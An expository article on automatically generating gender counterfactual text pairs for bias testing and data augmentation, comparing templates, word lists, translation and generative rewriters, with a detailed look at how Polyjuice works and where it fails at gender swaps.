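# Generating gender counterfactuals automatically with Polyjuice, gender rewriters and text-editing models

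## What a gender counterfactual is and what it is used for

A gender counterfactual is a copy of a text in which a person's gender is different and everything else is the same, as far as the language allows. *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2018) pairs "The doctor ran because he is late" with "The doctor ran because she is late" to check whether software ties doctors more closely to men than to women. Researchers build such pairs mainly to test language systems for gender bias and to balance the text that systems learn from.

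A counterfactual pair is useful because its two texts differ so little. If they differ only in gender and a model's outputs differ, gender is the likely cause. If the copy is also shorter or clumsier than the original, it is unclear which difference mattered. The copy should therefore be a minimal edit, meaning the smallest set of changes that makes the new gender consistent throughout the text. Changing one "she" in a long biography and leaving the other pronouns alone would be a smaller edit, but the result would no longer describe one person. The number of changed words is thus a poor measure of whether an edit is minimal. Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) point out in *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* that long texts often need several edits to remove every reference to an attribute.

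Sometimes a single phrase states two attributes. The editing instructions in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) turn "a gay man" into "a gay woman", which changes the gender and keeps the orientation. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) similarly instruct their editor, the language model Claude Opus, to change every signal of the subject's gender and nothing else, not even awkward phrasing. The editor may declare an edit infeasible.

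### Testing a system and balancing its training data

To test a system, researchers run both texts through it and compare the outputs. Lu and colleagues did this for coreference resolution, which means working out which words in a text refer to the same person. They measured how strongly a system linked "doctor" to "he" in one sentence and to "she" in the other. Recent audits apply the same design to whole documents. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models that rank emergency patients by urgency, uses 9,346 case descriptions whose copies differ in the patient's gender and first name but not in the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications or allergies. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) uses a lexicon of 192 word pairs to test whether a model's feedback on student essays changes when the gendered words are swapped. Fryer and colleagues call a changed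 prediction a "flip", and the flip rate is the share of pairs that flip.

A changed answer after a gender swap does not by itself prove bias. In *Compared to What?* (2026), swapping the patient's gender in medical questions changed a model's answer 15% of the time, but a harmless paraphrase could change it too. This is another reason to change only what the gender swap requires.

The training use goes by the name that Lu and colleagues gave it, counterfactual data augmentation (CDA). It starts from a dataset D of texts x with correct answers y. An editing function c turns each text into its gender counterfactual, and the new dataset is

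D ∪ {(c(x), y)}

that is, every original plus every copy, with the answer carried over. Suppose 90 sentences about doctors contain "he" and 10 contain "she". After augmentation each pronoun occurs 100 times, and a model gains nothing by guessing that a doctor is a man. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, CDA cut a coreference system's occupation bias by 66% at no cost in accuracy. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, prefer to replace texts rather than add copies: each document has an even chance of being swapped, so the collection keeps its size.

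### Counterfactual fairness

Behind both uses stands a norm: the output should not change when only the gender does. Its formal ancestor comes from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different demographic group. In symbols,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

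for every outcome y and every alternative value a′. A is the protected attribute, X the person's other observable features, U the background factors that nothing else in the causal model influences, and Ŷ the prediction. The arrow means "set A to this value and let the consequences follow". One of their examples is a car insurer in a world where members of one race are likelier to drive red cars but no likelier to have accidents. Setting race to another value can then change the colour of the car as well.

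A text edit lets no consequences follow. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, carried the idea over to text in a narrower form. A classifier f is counterfactually fair, for a given method Φ of generating copies and a tolerance ε, if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε for every text x and every copy x′ in Φ(x).

"Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness" opens with a classifier that rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2% likely. The paper stresses that its interventions change words in a text, not anyone's actual identity.

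A system can pass a test based on the textual definition and still be unfair under the causal one. Suppose a job application says that Anna took three years away from work to raise children. Changing Anna to Adam in the text keeps the career break, but in Kusner and colleagues' counterfactual world, Adam might never have taken it. A screening model that marks down every career break will give both texts the same score and still put women at a disadvantage. Passing the test shows only that the system does not react to the gendered words. The textual definition is easier to apply, though, because it only requires editing the text. The causal definition requires a model of how gender shapes a life, and Kusner and colleagues concede that specifying one is a strong assumption.

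### One sentence, two people, four versions

Take an invented sentence: "Anna said her brother had lost his keys." The instruction "change the gender" does not settle what the copy should be, because there are two people in it. Each has a coreference chain, the set of words that refer to that person. "Anna" and "her" form one chain, "brother" and "his" the other. (The word "her" stands next to "brother" but belongs to Anna.) An editor can change either chain, both or neither:

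| Anna | Her brother | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| kept | kept | Anna said her brother had lost his keys. |
| changed | kept | Adam said his brother had lost his keys. |
| kept | changed | Anna said her sister had lost her keys. |
| changed | changed | Adam said his sister had lost her keys. |

A text that mentions n people has 2ⁿ versions if each person can be either of two genders. Swapping every gendered word always produces the version in which everyone's gender has changed. The survey *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of "Mary likes her mother Jan" becoming "E1 likes his father E2", where E1 and E2 are placeholders for the names. This may be good enough for balancing a large collection of text, but not for finding out how a system treats Anna in a text about her and her brother, because a different output could just as well come from the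 change to her brother. The input therefore has to specify which person to change. The rewriter in *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) takes the text, one word in it that identifies the person, and the target gender.

Changing one person's gender can also make a sentence ambiguous. In "Anna said her brother had lost his keys", "his" almost certainly refers to her brother. In "Adam said his brother had lost his keys", the keys could also be Adam's. *Counter-GAP* (2023), a test set for coreference systems, counts a counterfactual as invalid if the correct reference changes or becomes impossible to determine. The Adam version is therefore invalid for testing coreference, though it would work well for testing a sentiment classifier.

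### What carries gender in English

Cao and Daumé (2019), in *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution*, separate several things that "gendered word" tends to lump together. Lexical gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "mother" or "Mrs." Referential gender appears when an expression such as "she" picks out a particular person. Social gender is a matter of expectation: on hearing "My cousin is a librarian", many speakers imagine a woman, though nothing in the sentence requires it. Grammatical gender, the sorting of nouns into classes with which other words must agree, is something English is generally held to lack. An editor therefore has a fairly short list of carriers to deal with:

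| Carrier | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | she → he | "her" and "his" each have two counterparts |
| Kinship terms | brother → sister | some, such as "cousin", have no gender to change |
| Other gendered nouns | waitress → waiter | "actress" is feminine, but "actor" may cover both |
| Titles | Mrs. → Mr. | "Mr." has several counterparts: Mrs., Miss, Ms. |
| First names | Anna → Adam | some names, such as "Taylor", are common to both |

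Spelling helps only a little in finding gendered words. *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* (2022) notes the endings "-man" and "-ess", but English usually leaves lexical gender unmarked, so a rule based on endings would miss words such as "nephew". Gender can also appear in unexpected places, such as e-mail addresses, where Matton and colleagues' editor has to change first names.

Names need to be changed along with pronouns. Lu and colleagues left a gendered word unchanged when it referred to someone with a proper name, to avoid calling Queen Elizabeth a king. Hall Maudslay and colleagues object that a passage such as "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive" then appears twice in the augmented data, unchanged, and strengthens the association that the method is meant to weaken.

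Words with only a stereotypical link to gender should stay unchanged. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, give "nurse" and "pilot" as examples, and Qian and colleagues leave "surgeon" and "pink" untouched. If an editor turned "Anna is a nurse" into "Adam is a surgeon", a change in the system's output could come from the new occupation rather than the new gender. Keeping the occupation is also useful in training data, where sentences like "Adam is a nurse" weaken the association between nurses and women.

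Pronouns look like the easy part, and mostly they are, except that the forms do not line up:

| Role | Masculine | Feminine | Singular "they" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | he | she | they |
| Object | him | her | them |
| Before a noun | his | her | their |
| Standing alone | his | hers | theirs |
| Reflexive | himself | herself | themselves, themself |

"Her" can correspond to either "him" or "his". "Her teacher was proud of her" should become "His teacher was proud of him", so a program that always picks the same counterpart will get one of the two wrong. Qian and colleagues show the rule-based tool AugLy turning "her friends cheek" into "him friends cheek". Lu and colleagues chose between the forms with part-of-speech tags, which mark the grammatical role of each word. The same problem occurs in the other direction, where "his" becomes "her" before a noun and "hers" on its own.

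### What a non-binary target adds

Using singular "they" may make the pronoun easier to choose, but it makes the rest of the sentence harder to rewrite. Sun, Webster and colleagues (2021) treat this rewriting as a separate task in *They, Them, Theirs*. Verbs must agree with the pronoun, so "she is late" becomes "they are late", but "Alex is late" keeps its "is". *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021) therefore includes a step that corrects agreement. Gendered nouns need a neutral form, and everyday English has one for "brother" ("sibling") but not for "uncle". The number of versions also grows with the number of people, and a sentence about two people with three possible genders each has nine.

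The larger problem is that "they" can also be plural. *WinoPron* (2024), a set of test sentences, reports this as its biggest source of ambiguity. If an advisor and a student meet to discuss "their future", the future may belong to one of them or to both. Qian and colleagues list three readings of a rewritten "they": a person known to be non-binary, a person of unstated gender, and several people. A tester who wants to know how a system treats non-binary people may therefore have to state the gender or use a neopronoun such as "xe" or "ze", because "they" alone can just remove the gender information.

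Current models are good at distinguishing the uses of "they". In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) had people and language models sort 174 instances of "they" from Reddit into plural, generic singular ("any expert worth their salt") and specific singular. The best model, Kimi K3, got 94.5% right, compared with 86.2% for the majority vote of the human annotators. However, Hartmann excluded instances that stayed ambiguous even in context, and a rewriter can create such instances.

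### Keeping the correct label

Elsewhere in language processing, "counterfactual" often refers to an edit that changes the correct label. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones, and positive into negative, without unnecessary changes. A good classifier should change its output to match the new label. One neural network trained on the original reviews scored 79.3% on originals and only 55.7% on the revised versions. A gender counterfactual, by contrast, keeps the label. A negative review by Anna is still negative when Adam signs it, so the classifier's output should stay the same. *Polyjuice* (Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) treats label flipping as just one of many relations between a text and its altered copy, so anyone who takes gender counterfactuals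 from this general-purpose generator has to select the pairs that keep the label.

Changing the gender in a text can change its correct label. Garg and colleagues use the term "asymmetric counterfactuals" for pairs whose outputs may rightly differ, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Some definitions require hate speech to target a minoritised group, so Qian and colleagues warn that a hateful text about women may lose its label when it is rewritten to be about men. The problem is clearer in medicine, where *EQUITRIAGE* leaves 22 case descriptions unpaired because they concern pregnancy or complaints such as ovarian or prostate disease. Researchers disagree about changing the gender of real people. *Counter-GAP* rejects copies that give historical figures another gender, whereas Qian and colleagues accept replacing Queen Victoria with a King Victor but advise against such copies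 for tasks like detecting misinformation.

### The models behind automatic generation

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the beginning of a sentence, it estimates how likely each possible next word is, and it can write by choosing one word after another. GPT-2, released by OpenAI in 2019, is one such model.

Wu and colleagues made Polyjuice by fine-tuning GPT-2 on pairs of sentences. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples for a particular task, building on its general language ability.

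A sequence-to-sequence model takes a whole text and generates another, as in translation. Qian and colleagues made their rewriter by fine-tuning one such model, BART, on 98,583 texts that people had rewritten by hand, 70% of them for gender and most of the rest for race or age.

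## Choosing between templates, word lists, translation and a generative model

Researchers were making gender pairs with templates and word lists well before anyone fine-tuned a model to do it, and many still do. Machine translation can also supply pairs, mostly for languages other than English. The best source depends on what the pairs are for. A test needs two texts that differ only in gender, while a training set mainly needs a lot of text in which most of the swaps are right.

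### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with slots, such as "The situation makes [PERSON] feel [EMOTION WORD]." Filling [PERSON] with "my son" in one version and "my daughter" in the other produces a pair. Nothing else can differ, because the tester wrote both the sentence and the fillers. A few templates and a list of fillers yield thousands of pairs.

Templates can be longer than a sentence. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) uses one to turn rows of census data into short profiles. A program writes both versions from the same row, so they differ only in the word for the person's sex and the pronouns that agree with it. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, matched their prompts just as strictly. Each prompt asks for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to approve a loan. Combining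 65 scenarios with two genders and four racial groups gives 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts mention neither gender nor race and call the person "they".

The census template produces unnatural sentences, such as "He has a Bachelors education (education number 13)" for a graduate. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) point out that templates are usually very short and express a single idea. Test sets also tend to contain only a few templates, often fewer than ten, and the reason for their wording is often unclear.

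The wording of a template matters a lot. Seshadri and colleagues reworded published templates by hand, for example by changing the tense or using a synonym, and had a small group of specialists vote on the new versions. They then repeated the original bias tests on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. One test checks whether a sentiment classifier gives significantly higher scores to sentences about men than to the same sentences about women, or the reverse. On this test, 13 of the 40 reworded templates gave a different result from the original. Nine no longer showed a significant difference in favour of men, three began to show one, and one switched to favouring women.

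Another test uses the template "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]" to measure which character traits the model associates more with men than with women. The model associated 21% of negative traits more with men when the template used "is", 71% when it used "was", and 3% when it used "can be described as". In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, switching from active to passive reversed the gender gap.

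A range from 3% to 71% would support almost any conclusion about the model's gender associations. Some of the variation is less worrying, because a small shift can push a result across a significance threshold, only one of the 40 sentiment rewordings gave a result in the opposite direction, and "was" does not mean quite the same as "is". Selvam, Dev and colleagues also found in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) that innocuous changes such as paraphrasing altered models' bias scores and rankings on two well-known test sets, Winogender and BiasNLI.

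Newer models are sensitive to wording too. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) tested six open models, varying whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. They compared the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" across these prompts. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), the difference averaged about 0.5 for most models. Prompts that resembled a bias test made "they" more likely and "he" less likely. When Gao and Kreiss made gender more prominent in two published benchmarks, the bias scores shifted and sometimes reversed. These edits change more than a paraphrase would, so the results are weaker evidence about harmless rewording. They do suggest that models may give unrepresentative answers to sentences that look like test items, as template sentences often do.

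Templates can also exaggerate the size of an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures how far apart the two gendered versions of a sentence lie in a model's internal representations. For Qwen2.5-7B, the separation dropped from 8.3 to 2.8 after another language model paraphrased the template sentences. A simple classifier could still tell the two groups apart almost perfectly, so the finding that the model encodes gender held. The paper advises auditors to expect effects roughly half as large in natural text as in templates.

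One remedy is to use several wordings and report how much the results vary. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, repeats its test with four reworded versions of the template. One of its models, GPT-6 Luna, had a bias score close to zero, which could have reflected training against the exact wording of the test. In the repeat, neither of the two models showed less bias specifically under the original template, so there was no sign of such training.

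### Word lists

Word-list substitution works on any text. A program finds each word that appears in a list of gendered pairs and replaces it with the other word in the pair. Lu and colleagues used 124 pairs. The method is fast, gives the same output every time and leaves unlisted words unchanged, which a generative model cannot guarantee.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues extended the list to first names, a method they call the names intervention. They used US Social Security records, which show how many boys and girls received each name, to pair the 2,500 most common masculine names with the 2,500 most common feminine ones. Paired names need to be similar in both frequency and strength of gender association. Matching on frequency alone might pair "John" with "Taylor", so that a man called Taylor would become a man called John. If names were matched only on strength of gender association, the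 very common "James" might become the rare "Sybil", which would then appear mostly in passages originally about men and become a masculine signal itself.

The solution treats each name n as a point v(n). Its coordinates are the number of people with that name who have its more common gender and the number who have the other. An algorithm called the Hungarian method then finds the one-to-one pairing π of masculine with feminine names that minimises the total distance

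Σ ‖v(m) − v(π(m))‖

summed over all masculine names m. Names that are also ordinary words, such as "Rose" and "Mark", require software that recognises names in context.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues argue for swapping half the documents instead of adding swapped copies because duplication distorts word statistics. Almost every word occurs an even number of times, hardly any word occurs exactly once, and the vocabulary is too small for the amount of text. They suspected that this would affect training, but their evidence is weak. Replacement beat duplication in 80% of the comparisons they counted, but many of the differences were not statistically significant.

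The evidence for including names is stronger. Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on its contexts. In embeddings trained on ordinary text, words with masculine and feminine associations form separate clusters. Replacing half the documents with gender-swapped versions, including swapped names, made these clusters 58% less pure for a news collection and 39% less pure for Wikipedia. The reductions were much smaller when names were left unchanged. Even with names swapped, a classifier could recover the original gender association of 89% of the words from Wikipedia.

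In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) applied the word list to Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies, and found mistakes. In one biography, "her Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another, Laura became Anthony but was still "teaching herself some Python", because the list did not include "herself" and "himself". The missing pair is easy to add, but removing "bachelor" would leave the word unchanged in the sentences where it does mean an unmarried man.

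Hall Maudslay and colleagues acknowledge further weaknesses of paired word lists. Pairing "manager" with "manageress" treats "manager" as masculine, though the word no longer is. "Mum" and "mom" are both in use, "uterus" has no counterpart, and a list of pairs leaves out non-binary people.

How often such errors occur depends on the list and the text. In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022) swapped words with a curated dictionary, checked the output by hand and judged 96% of it correct. Tokpo and Calders compared word lists with a generative model they had trained for the task, using two automatic measures, perplexity and transfer accuracy. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a lower value usually means more fluent writing. Transfer accuracy is the share of copies that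 a classifier assigns to the target gender.

| Text | Biographies: perplexity | Biographies: transfer accuracy | Online comments: perplexity | Online comments: transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 56.6 | 0.0% | 100.8 | 21.3% |
| Word list without names | 72.8 | 98.4% | 104.6 | 74.7% |
| Word list with names | 59.8 | 98.7% | 109.5 | 75.7% |
| Trained model | 59.7 | 99.0% | 92.8 | 76.3% |

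On the biographies, the trained model does only slightly better than the word list with names. But neither measure is good at detecting the errors above. A classifier will correctly label a text full of "he" and "his" as being about a man, whatever degree it gives him, and one absurd word barely changes an average. On the comments, the model's copies are more fluent than the originals, possibly because the model corrected some of the typing and grammar mistakes that Tokpo and Calders note in the originals. If so, the two texts in a pair differ in more than gender.

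An error rate of a few per cent is probably tolerable for balancing a large collection, but it is more serious in a test, where a faulty swap such as "Spinster of Accountancy" could by itself change a system's output.

### Translating a test set into another language

Many languages mark gender on adjectives and verbs as well as on pronouns and nouns, so swapping listed words is not enough. Translation can produce the gendered forms without hand-written grammar rules. Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *EuroGEST*, translated 3,565 English sentences about gender stereotypes into 29 European languages. "I gave up easily without a fight" has no gender in English, but an Italian speaker has to choose between "arreso" and "arresa". To get both forms, the researchers added "The man said" or "The woman said" to each sentence, ran both versions through Google Translate and removed the added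 words.

Rowe and colleagues then removed poor translations using an automatic quality score and compared the two versions of each remaining sentence. If the versions were identical, they counted the sentence as neutral in that language. If the versions differed by at most two letters in one word, they kept them as a gendered pair, and if they differed by more, they discarded them. The strict limit helps because two separate translations may also differ in ways unrelated to gender. This left 14,538 pairs in 20 languages. In a sample of all the translated sentences, including neutral ones, expert translators rated the quality at 90.8 out of 100 on average and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels.

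The filter also removes good pairs. Losses at this stage were heaviest in the Slavic languages, probably because many of their sentences show gender on more than one word. The test set therefore favours sentences with little gender marking.

### Masculine defaults and round-trip translation

Translation systems tend to use masculine forms when the source leaves gender open. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque into gendered languages and found a preference for masculine job titles in every system. In *ConGA* (2026), two models translating from English into Italian overused masculine forms and underused feminine ones, particularly for neutral or ambiguous sentences. Translating a test set carelessly could therefore put masculine forms in both halves of a counterfactual pair.

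*Exploiting Biased Models to De-bias Text* (Amrhein, Schottmann and colleagues, 2023) uses this default to train a rewriter for German, where masculine nouns often stand for people of any gender. The rewriter produces gender-fair text, which explicitly marks all genders, as in "Leser*innen" for "readers". Training such a model takes a very large number of sentence pairs. The researchers collected sentences from the web that already contained gender-fair forms and translated them into English and back. Most English nouns for people do not show gender, and about 90% of the gender-fair forms came back as masculine ones. The model was then trained to turn the round-trip version into the original. The method produced 8.8 million pairs without hand-written grammar rules.

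Round-trip translation can also change the rest of the sentence. Amrhein and colleagues therefore kept only its replacements for the gender-fair words and put them into the original sentence. This lowered the rewriter's word error rate, roughly the share of words that differ from a human-made reference, from 17.95% to 16.36%. More varied training data reduced it to 13.18%, compared with 15.01% for an elaborate rule-based system and 20.56% for the unchanged text. In a survey, 294 volunteers, recruited largely through groups opposed to gender discrimination, rated how gender-fair the texts were from 1 to 5. The originals averaged 1.79, the rewriter's output 2.93 and a human's version 3.98.

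These pairs go from masculine to gender-fair wording, but most bias tests need pairs that go from a man to a woman. A translation system can be steered towards one gender, but only imprecisely. Amrhein and colleagues fine-tuned their English-to-German system to follow a gender tag, and 36% of the forms were still masculine when the tag was feminine.

Unrelated rewording is an even bigger problem in testing. On the medical questions in *Compared to What?*, paraphrasing a single sentence changed the answer in 14.1% of cases, almost as often as swapping the gender did. If only one text in a pair has been through round-trip translation, a different answer may have nothing to do with gender.

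### Generating directly in a language or going through English

Someone who needs pairs in German or Swahili can ask a model to edit the original directly, or generate the copy in English and translate it. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes for Arabic, German, Spanish, Hindi and Swahili with three open models. The models had to change a text just enough for a classifier to give it a different label, either a new topic or a new logical relation between two sentences. The task was not about gender, and a high flip rate meant success, though it would be a warning in a bias test.

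Going through English usually flipped more labels, but the copies were on average 15.44% less similar to the originals and 38% less fluent. The loss was greatest for Swahili. When the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, edited Swahili texts to change their topic, similarity fell from 0.88 to 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower similarity to machine translation artefacts.

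This looks like a poor tradeoff for gender pairs, because the two texts need to be similar and the label does not need to flip. Part of the loss of similarity may come from comparing a translated copy with an original that did not go through the same system. Translating both texts and discarding pairs that differ too much, as Rowe and colleagues did, should reduce it.

In direct generation, the models returned the text unchanged in 6.7% of cases on the topic task and 2.1% on the other. Sometimes they only inserted a "not", contradicted earlier parts of the text, or wrote in the wrong language, especially when the target was Arabic or Swahili. Unchanged texts and wrong languages would also spoil gender pairs, but a program can detect both. The three models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes.

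The generated texts had mixed results as training data. On the topic task, adding generated texts in all six languages, including English, reliably raised accuracy only for English and Spanish, and lowered accuracy for Swahili with all three generators. One reason was that many of these texts changed the classifier's output without changing the correct label, so the new label was wrong. Gender counterfactuals normally keep the original label and should largely avoid this problem.

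### What a generative model adds and what it costs

A generative model can work on real documents and take context into account. It can recognise that a "Bachelor of Accountancy" is a degree, change "herself" without needing a list entry and carry the new gender through a whole coreference chain. It can also change one person and leave the others alone, which is an advantage when testing how a system treats that person. Tokpo and Calders (2024), in *FairFlow*, see this as a limitation of Qian and colleagues' rewriter. In their example, a man called Torii becomes a woman called Tara, but "his men" only becomes "her men".

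The main drawback of a generative model is that its errors are harder to find. A word list that turns "Bachelor" into "Spinster" does so every time, so a single search finds all the cases. A model may handle the same word correctly a hundred times and then get it wrong. It may also tidy up the prose, or change an adjective or an occupation along with the pronoun because of its own gender associations. The masculine defaults in translation show that such associations affect what models write. Pairs from a model therefore need checking before anyone uses them for measurement.

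Computing power matters little for a few thousand test texts, but for billions of words of training text, a word list needs far less of it than a generative model. Tokpo and Calders found that large conversational models such as ChatGPT write good counterfactuals without any examples, but considered them too inefficient where resources are limited. The methods also combine well. Tokpo and Calders start from word-list output, use language models to find and replace the words that do not fit, and train a smaller generator on the result.

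| Source of pairs | Jobs it suits | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | Testing for one specific association under exact control | Use several wordings and report the spread |
| Word list with names | Balancing large English collections; a cheap first version of test pairs | Search for words with a second meaning and for missing pairs |
| Translating a test set | Testing in languages that mark gender on many words | State the gender in the source, translate both versions and filter out other differences |
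| Round-trip translation | Training a rewriter that makes text gender-fair | Keep only the gendered words from the round trip |
| Generative model | Testing on real documents, especially with several people in them; balancing smaller collections | Check for missed words, extra edits and changed meaning |

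## Using Polyjuice to change gender in a sentence

Polyjuice generates several altered versions of a sentence, and the user picks the useful ones. Wu and colleagues designed it this way because earlier generators usually served a single purpose, such as finding an edit that changes a classifier's output. A single varied set of edits can be used to train, test and explain a model. Polyjuice has no setting for changing gender, but a user can try to get this change by choosing where the edits go and checking the results, or by training Polyjuice further.

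### The prompt, the blanks and the codes

A Polyjuice prompt consists of, in order, the original sentence, a control code that names the kind of change, and a copy of the sentence in which [BLANK] replaces some of the words. The model writes text for the blanks from left to right, and a program puts it into the copy. In Wu and colleagues' example, the original is "It is great for kids.", the code is "negation" and the copy is "It is [BLANK] great for [BLANK]." The model writes "not" and "children", which gives "It is not great for children."

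Polyjuice is built on GPT-2, which writes from left to right and normally uses only earlier words. But the whole blanked copy comes before the fillings, so the words on both sides of a blank can influence what goes into it.

Users can specify as much or as little as they like. If they give only the original, Polyjuice chooses the code and the blanks itself. A blank can replace a word, a phrase or the entire sentence. There are eight codes:

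| Code | What it changes | Possible result for "A dog is embraced by the woman" |
|---|---|---|
| negation | Adds or removes a negation | A dog is not embraced by the woman. |
| quantifier | Changes a number or amount | Three dogs are embraced by the woman. |
| shuffle | Moves or swaps phrases | A woman is embraced by the dog. |
| lexical | Replaces one word or noun phrase with another of the same grammatical type | A dog is attacked by the woman. |
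| resemantic | Replaces a short phrase | A dog is wrapped in a blanket. |
| insert | Adds a short phrase | A dog is embraced by the little woman. |
| delete | Removes a short phrase | A dog is embraced. |
| restructure | Changes the grammatical structure | A dog is hugging the woman. |

Changing "the woman" to "the man" falls under the lexical code, but so does changing her to "the girl", "the vet" or "the child".

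### Training data and the fluency filter

Wu and colleagues trained Polyjuice on pairs of similar sentences. They combined six existing collections, including film reviews that workers had edited to reverse the verdict, paraphrases, sentences with words swapped around, and puzzle sentences that differ in one key word. They also searched three other text collections for sentences that happened to be similar. None of these sources focuses on gender.

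A program gave each pair a code by comparing the parts of speech and grammatical structure of its two sentences. Pairs with several changes got the code of the change that altered the meaning most. "It is not great for children" therefore counts as negation, even though "kids" also became "children". Of the resulting 186,451 pairs, 44,750 have the lexical code, the most of any code, and 3,462 have the quantifier code, the fewest.

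Each pair was then turned into several prompts with blanks of different sizes, from just the changed words to the whole sentence. The resulting 657,144 prompts, about 3.5 per pair, taught the model to fill blanks of any length. Fine-tuning took around eight hours on two graphics cards.

Wu and colleagues limited each training example to 120 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The original, the blanked copy and the fillings all had to fit within that limit, so Polyjuice suits single sentences. A user would have to process a whole biography one sentence at a time, and a "she" in the fifth sentence would be separated from the name in the first.

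Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense, so Polyjuice filters its output. GPT-2 assigns a probability P to the original x and to the altered copy x̂, and the filter drops the copy if

log P(x) − log P(x̂) > 10

for the full sentence or for the changed part. With natural logarithms, a copy at the threshold is about 22,000 times less probable than the original. This is a generous limit, and many gender mistakes will pass. "Adam lost her keys" is a perfectly ordinary sentence, even if the keys were supposed to be his own.

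Wu and colleagues suggest a stricter limit for fully automatic use. For gender pairs, a stricter limit could introduce bias, because a language model that associates nurses with women will probably give "Adam is a nurse" a lower score than "Anna is a nurse". The filter would then tend to remove copies that go against stereotypes.

### How well it did in its own evaluation

Wu and colleagues used 300 sentences to compare Polyjuice with three language models they had not fine-tuned. Lower is better in every column of the table. Self-BLEU measures how much the outputs for one sentence resemble each other, and the other two columns measure how far the outputs are from the original sentence.

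| Generator | Share of words edited | Change in grammatical structure | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.14 | 1.32 | 0.47 |
| Polyjuice | 0.25 | 2.13 | 0.34 |
| T5 | misprinted in the paper | 3.50 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 0.70 | 6.35 | 0.18 |

GPT-2 was a weak baseline because it received only the first two words of each sentence and could hardly stay close to the rest. T5 and RoBERTa filled gaps in the sentence without access to the original words. Polyjuice's output was closer to the original than T5's and more varied than that of RoBERTa, which can only replace individual words. But variety is of little use for gender pairs, because once the person and the target gender are fixed, there is usually one correct copy, apart from the choice of name. RoBERTa's smaller edits would therefore be the better starting point.

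The codes help, but they do not guarantee the intended change. Wu and colleagues gave Polyjuice 300 prompts per code and counted a success if at least one of its three best outputs showed the right kind of change. They compared the results with those of a version trained without codes. With the codes, success rose most for negation, from 5% to 47%. For quantifiers it rose from 50% to 56%, and the average gain was 26 percentage points. Some attempts failed because the blanks were in a place where the intended change was impossible. Others failed because the model tended to change a particular word whatever the code, such as "two" in "two dogs are running".

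Crowd workers judged whether outputs were likely to come from a native speaker. They said yes for 78% of edited film-review sentences, 76% of edited questions and 86% of edited sentences from an inference task, in which a system decides whether one sentence follows from another.

These rates are acceptable if a person checks every sentence, which is how Wu and colleagues used Polyjuice. Their workers labelled its outputs instead of writing counterfactuals from scratch. For the inference task, labelling took about 36 seconds per usable sentence, around 70% less than the two minutes Kaushik and colleagues reported for writing one. A person checking gender pairs would save less time if most outputs did not change the gender.

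### Why it does not change gender reliably

Polyjuice has no control code for gender, so the user has to rely on blanks, which the model fills with whatever is plausible. In "[BLANK] lost the keys", "he", "they", "Maria" and "the driver" all fit. The training pairs also influence the choice. Wu and colleagues noticed that negative words were slightly more likely than positive ones in some contexts, so changing the person in a sentence could also change its tone.

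The problem grows with the number of blanks. For an original x, a code c and a blanked copy b, the model gives the fillings a₁ to aₖ the probability

P(a₁, …, aₖ | x, c, b) = ∏ P(aᵢ | x, c, b, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁)

Each filling depends on the earlier ones, so "he" becomes more likely once the model has written "Adam". But the prompt doesn't mark which blanks refer to the same person, and the model can still write "Adam" in one and "her" in the next. The original sentence is also part of the prompt, and its feminine words may make "her" more likely.

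No published test appears to measure how often Polyjuice correctly changes a sentence about a woman into one about a man, or the reverse. Fryer and colleagues, who tried it on references to Islam, knew of no earlier use of Polyjuice in fairness testing.

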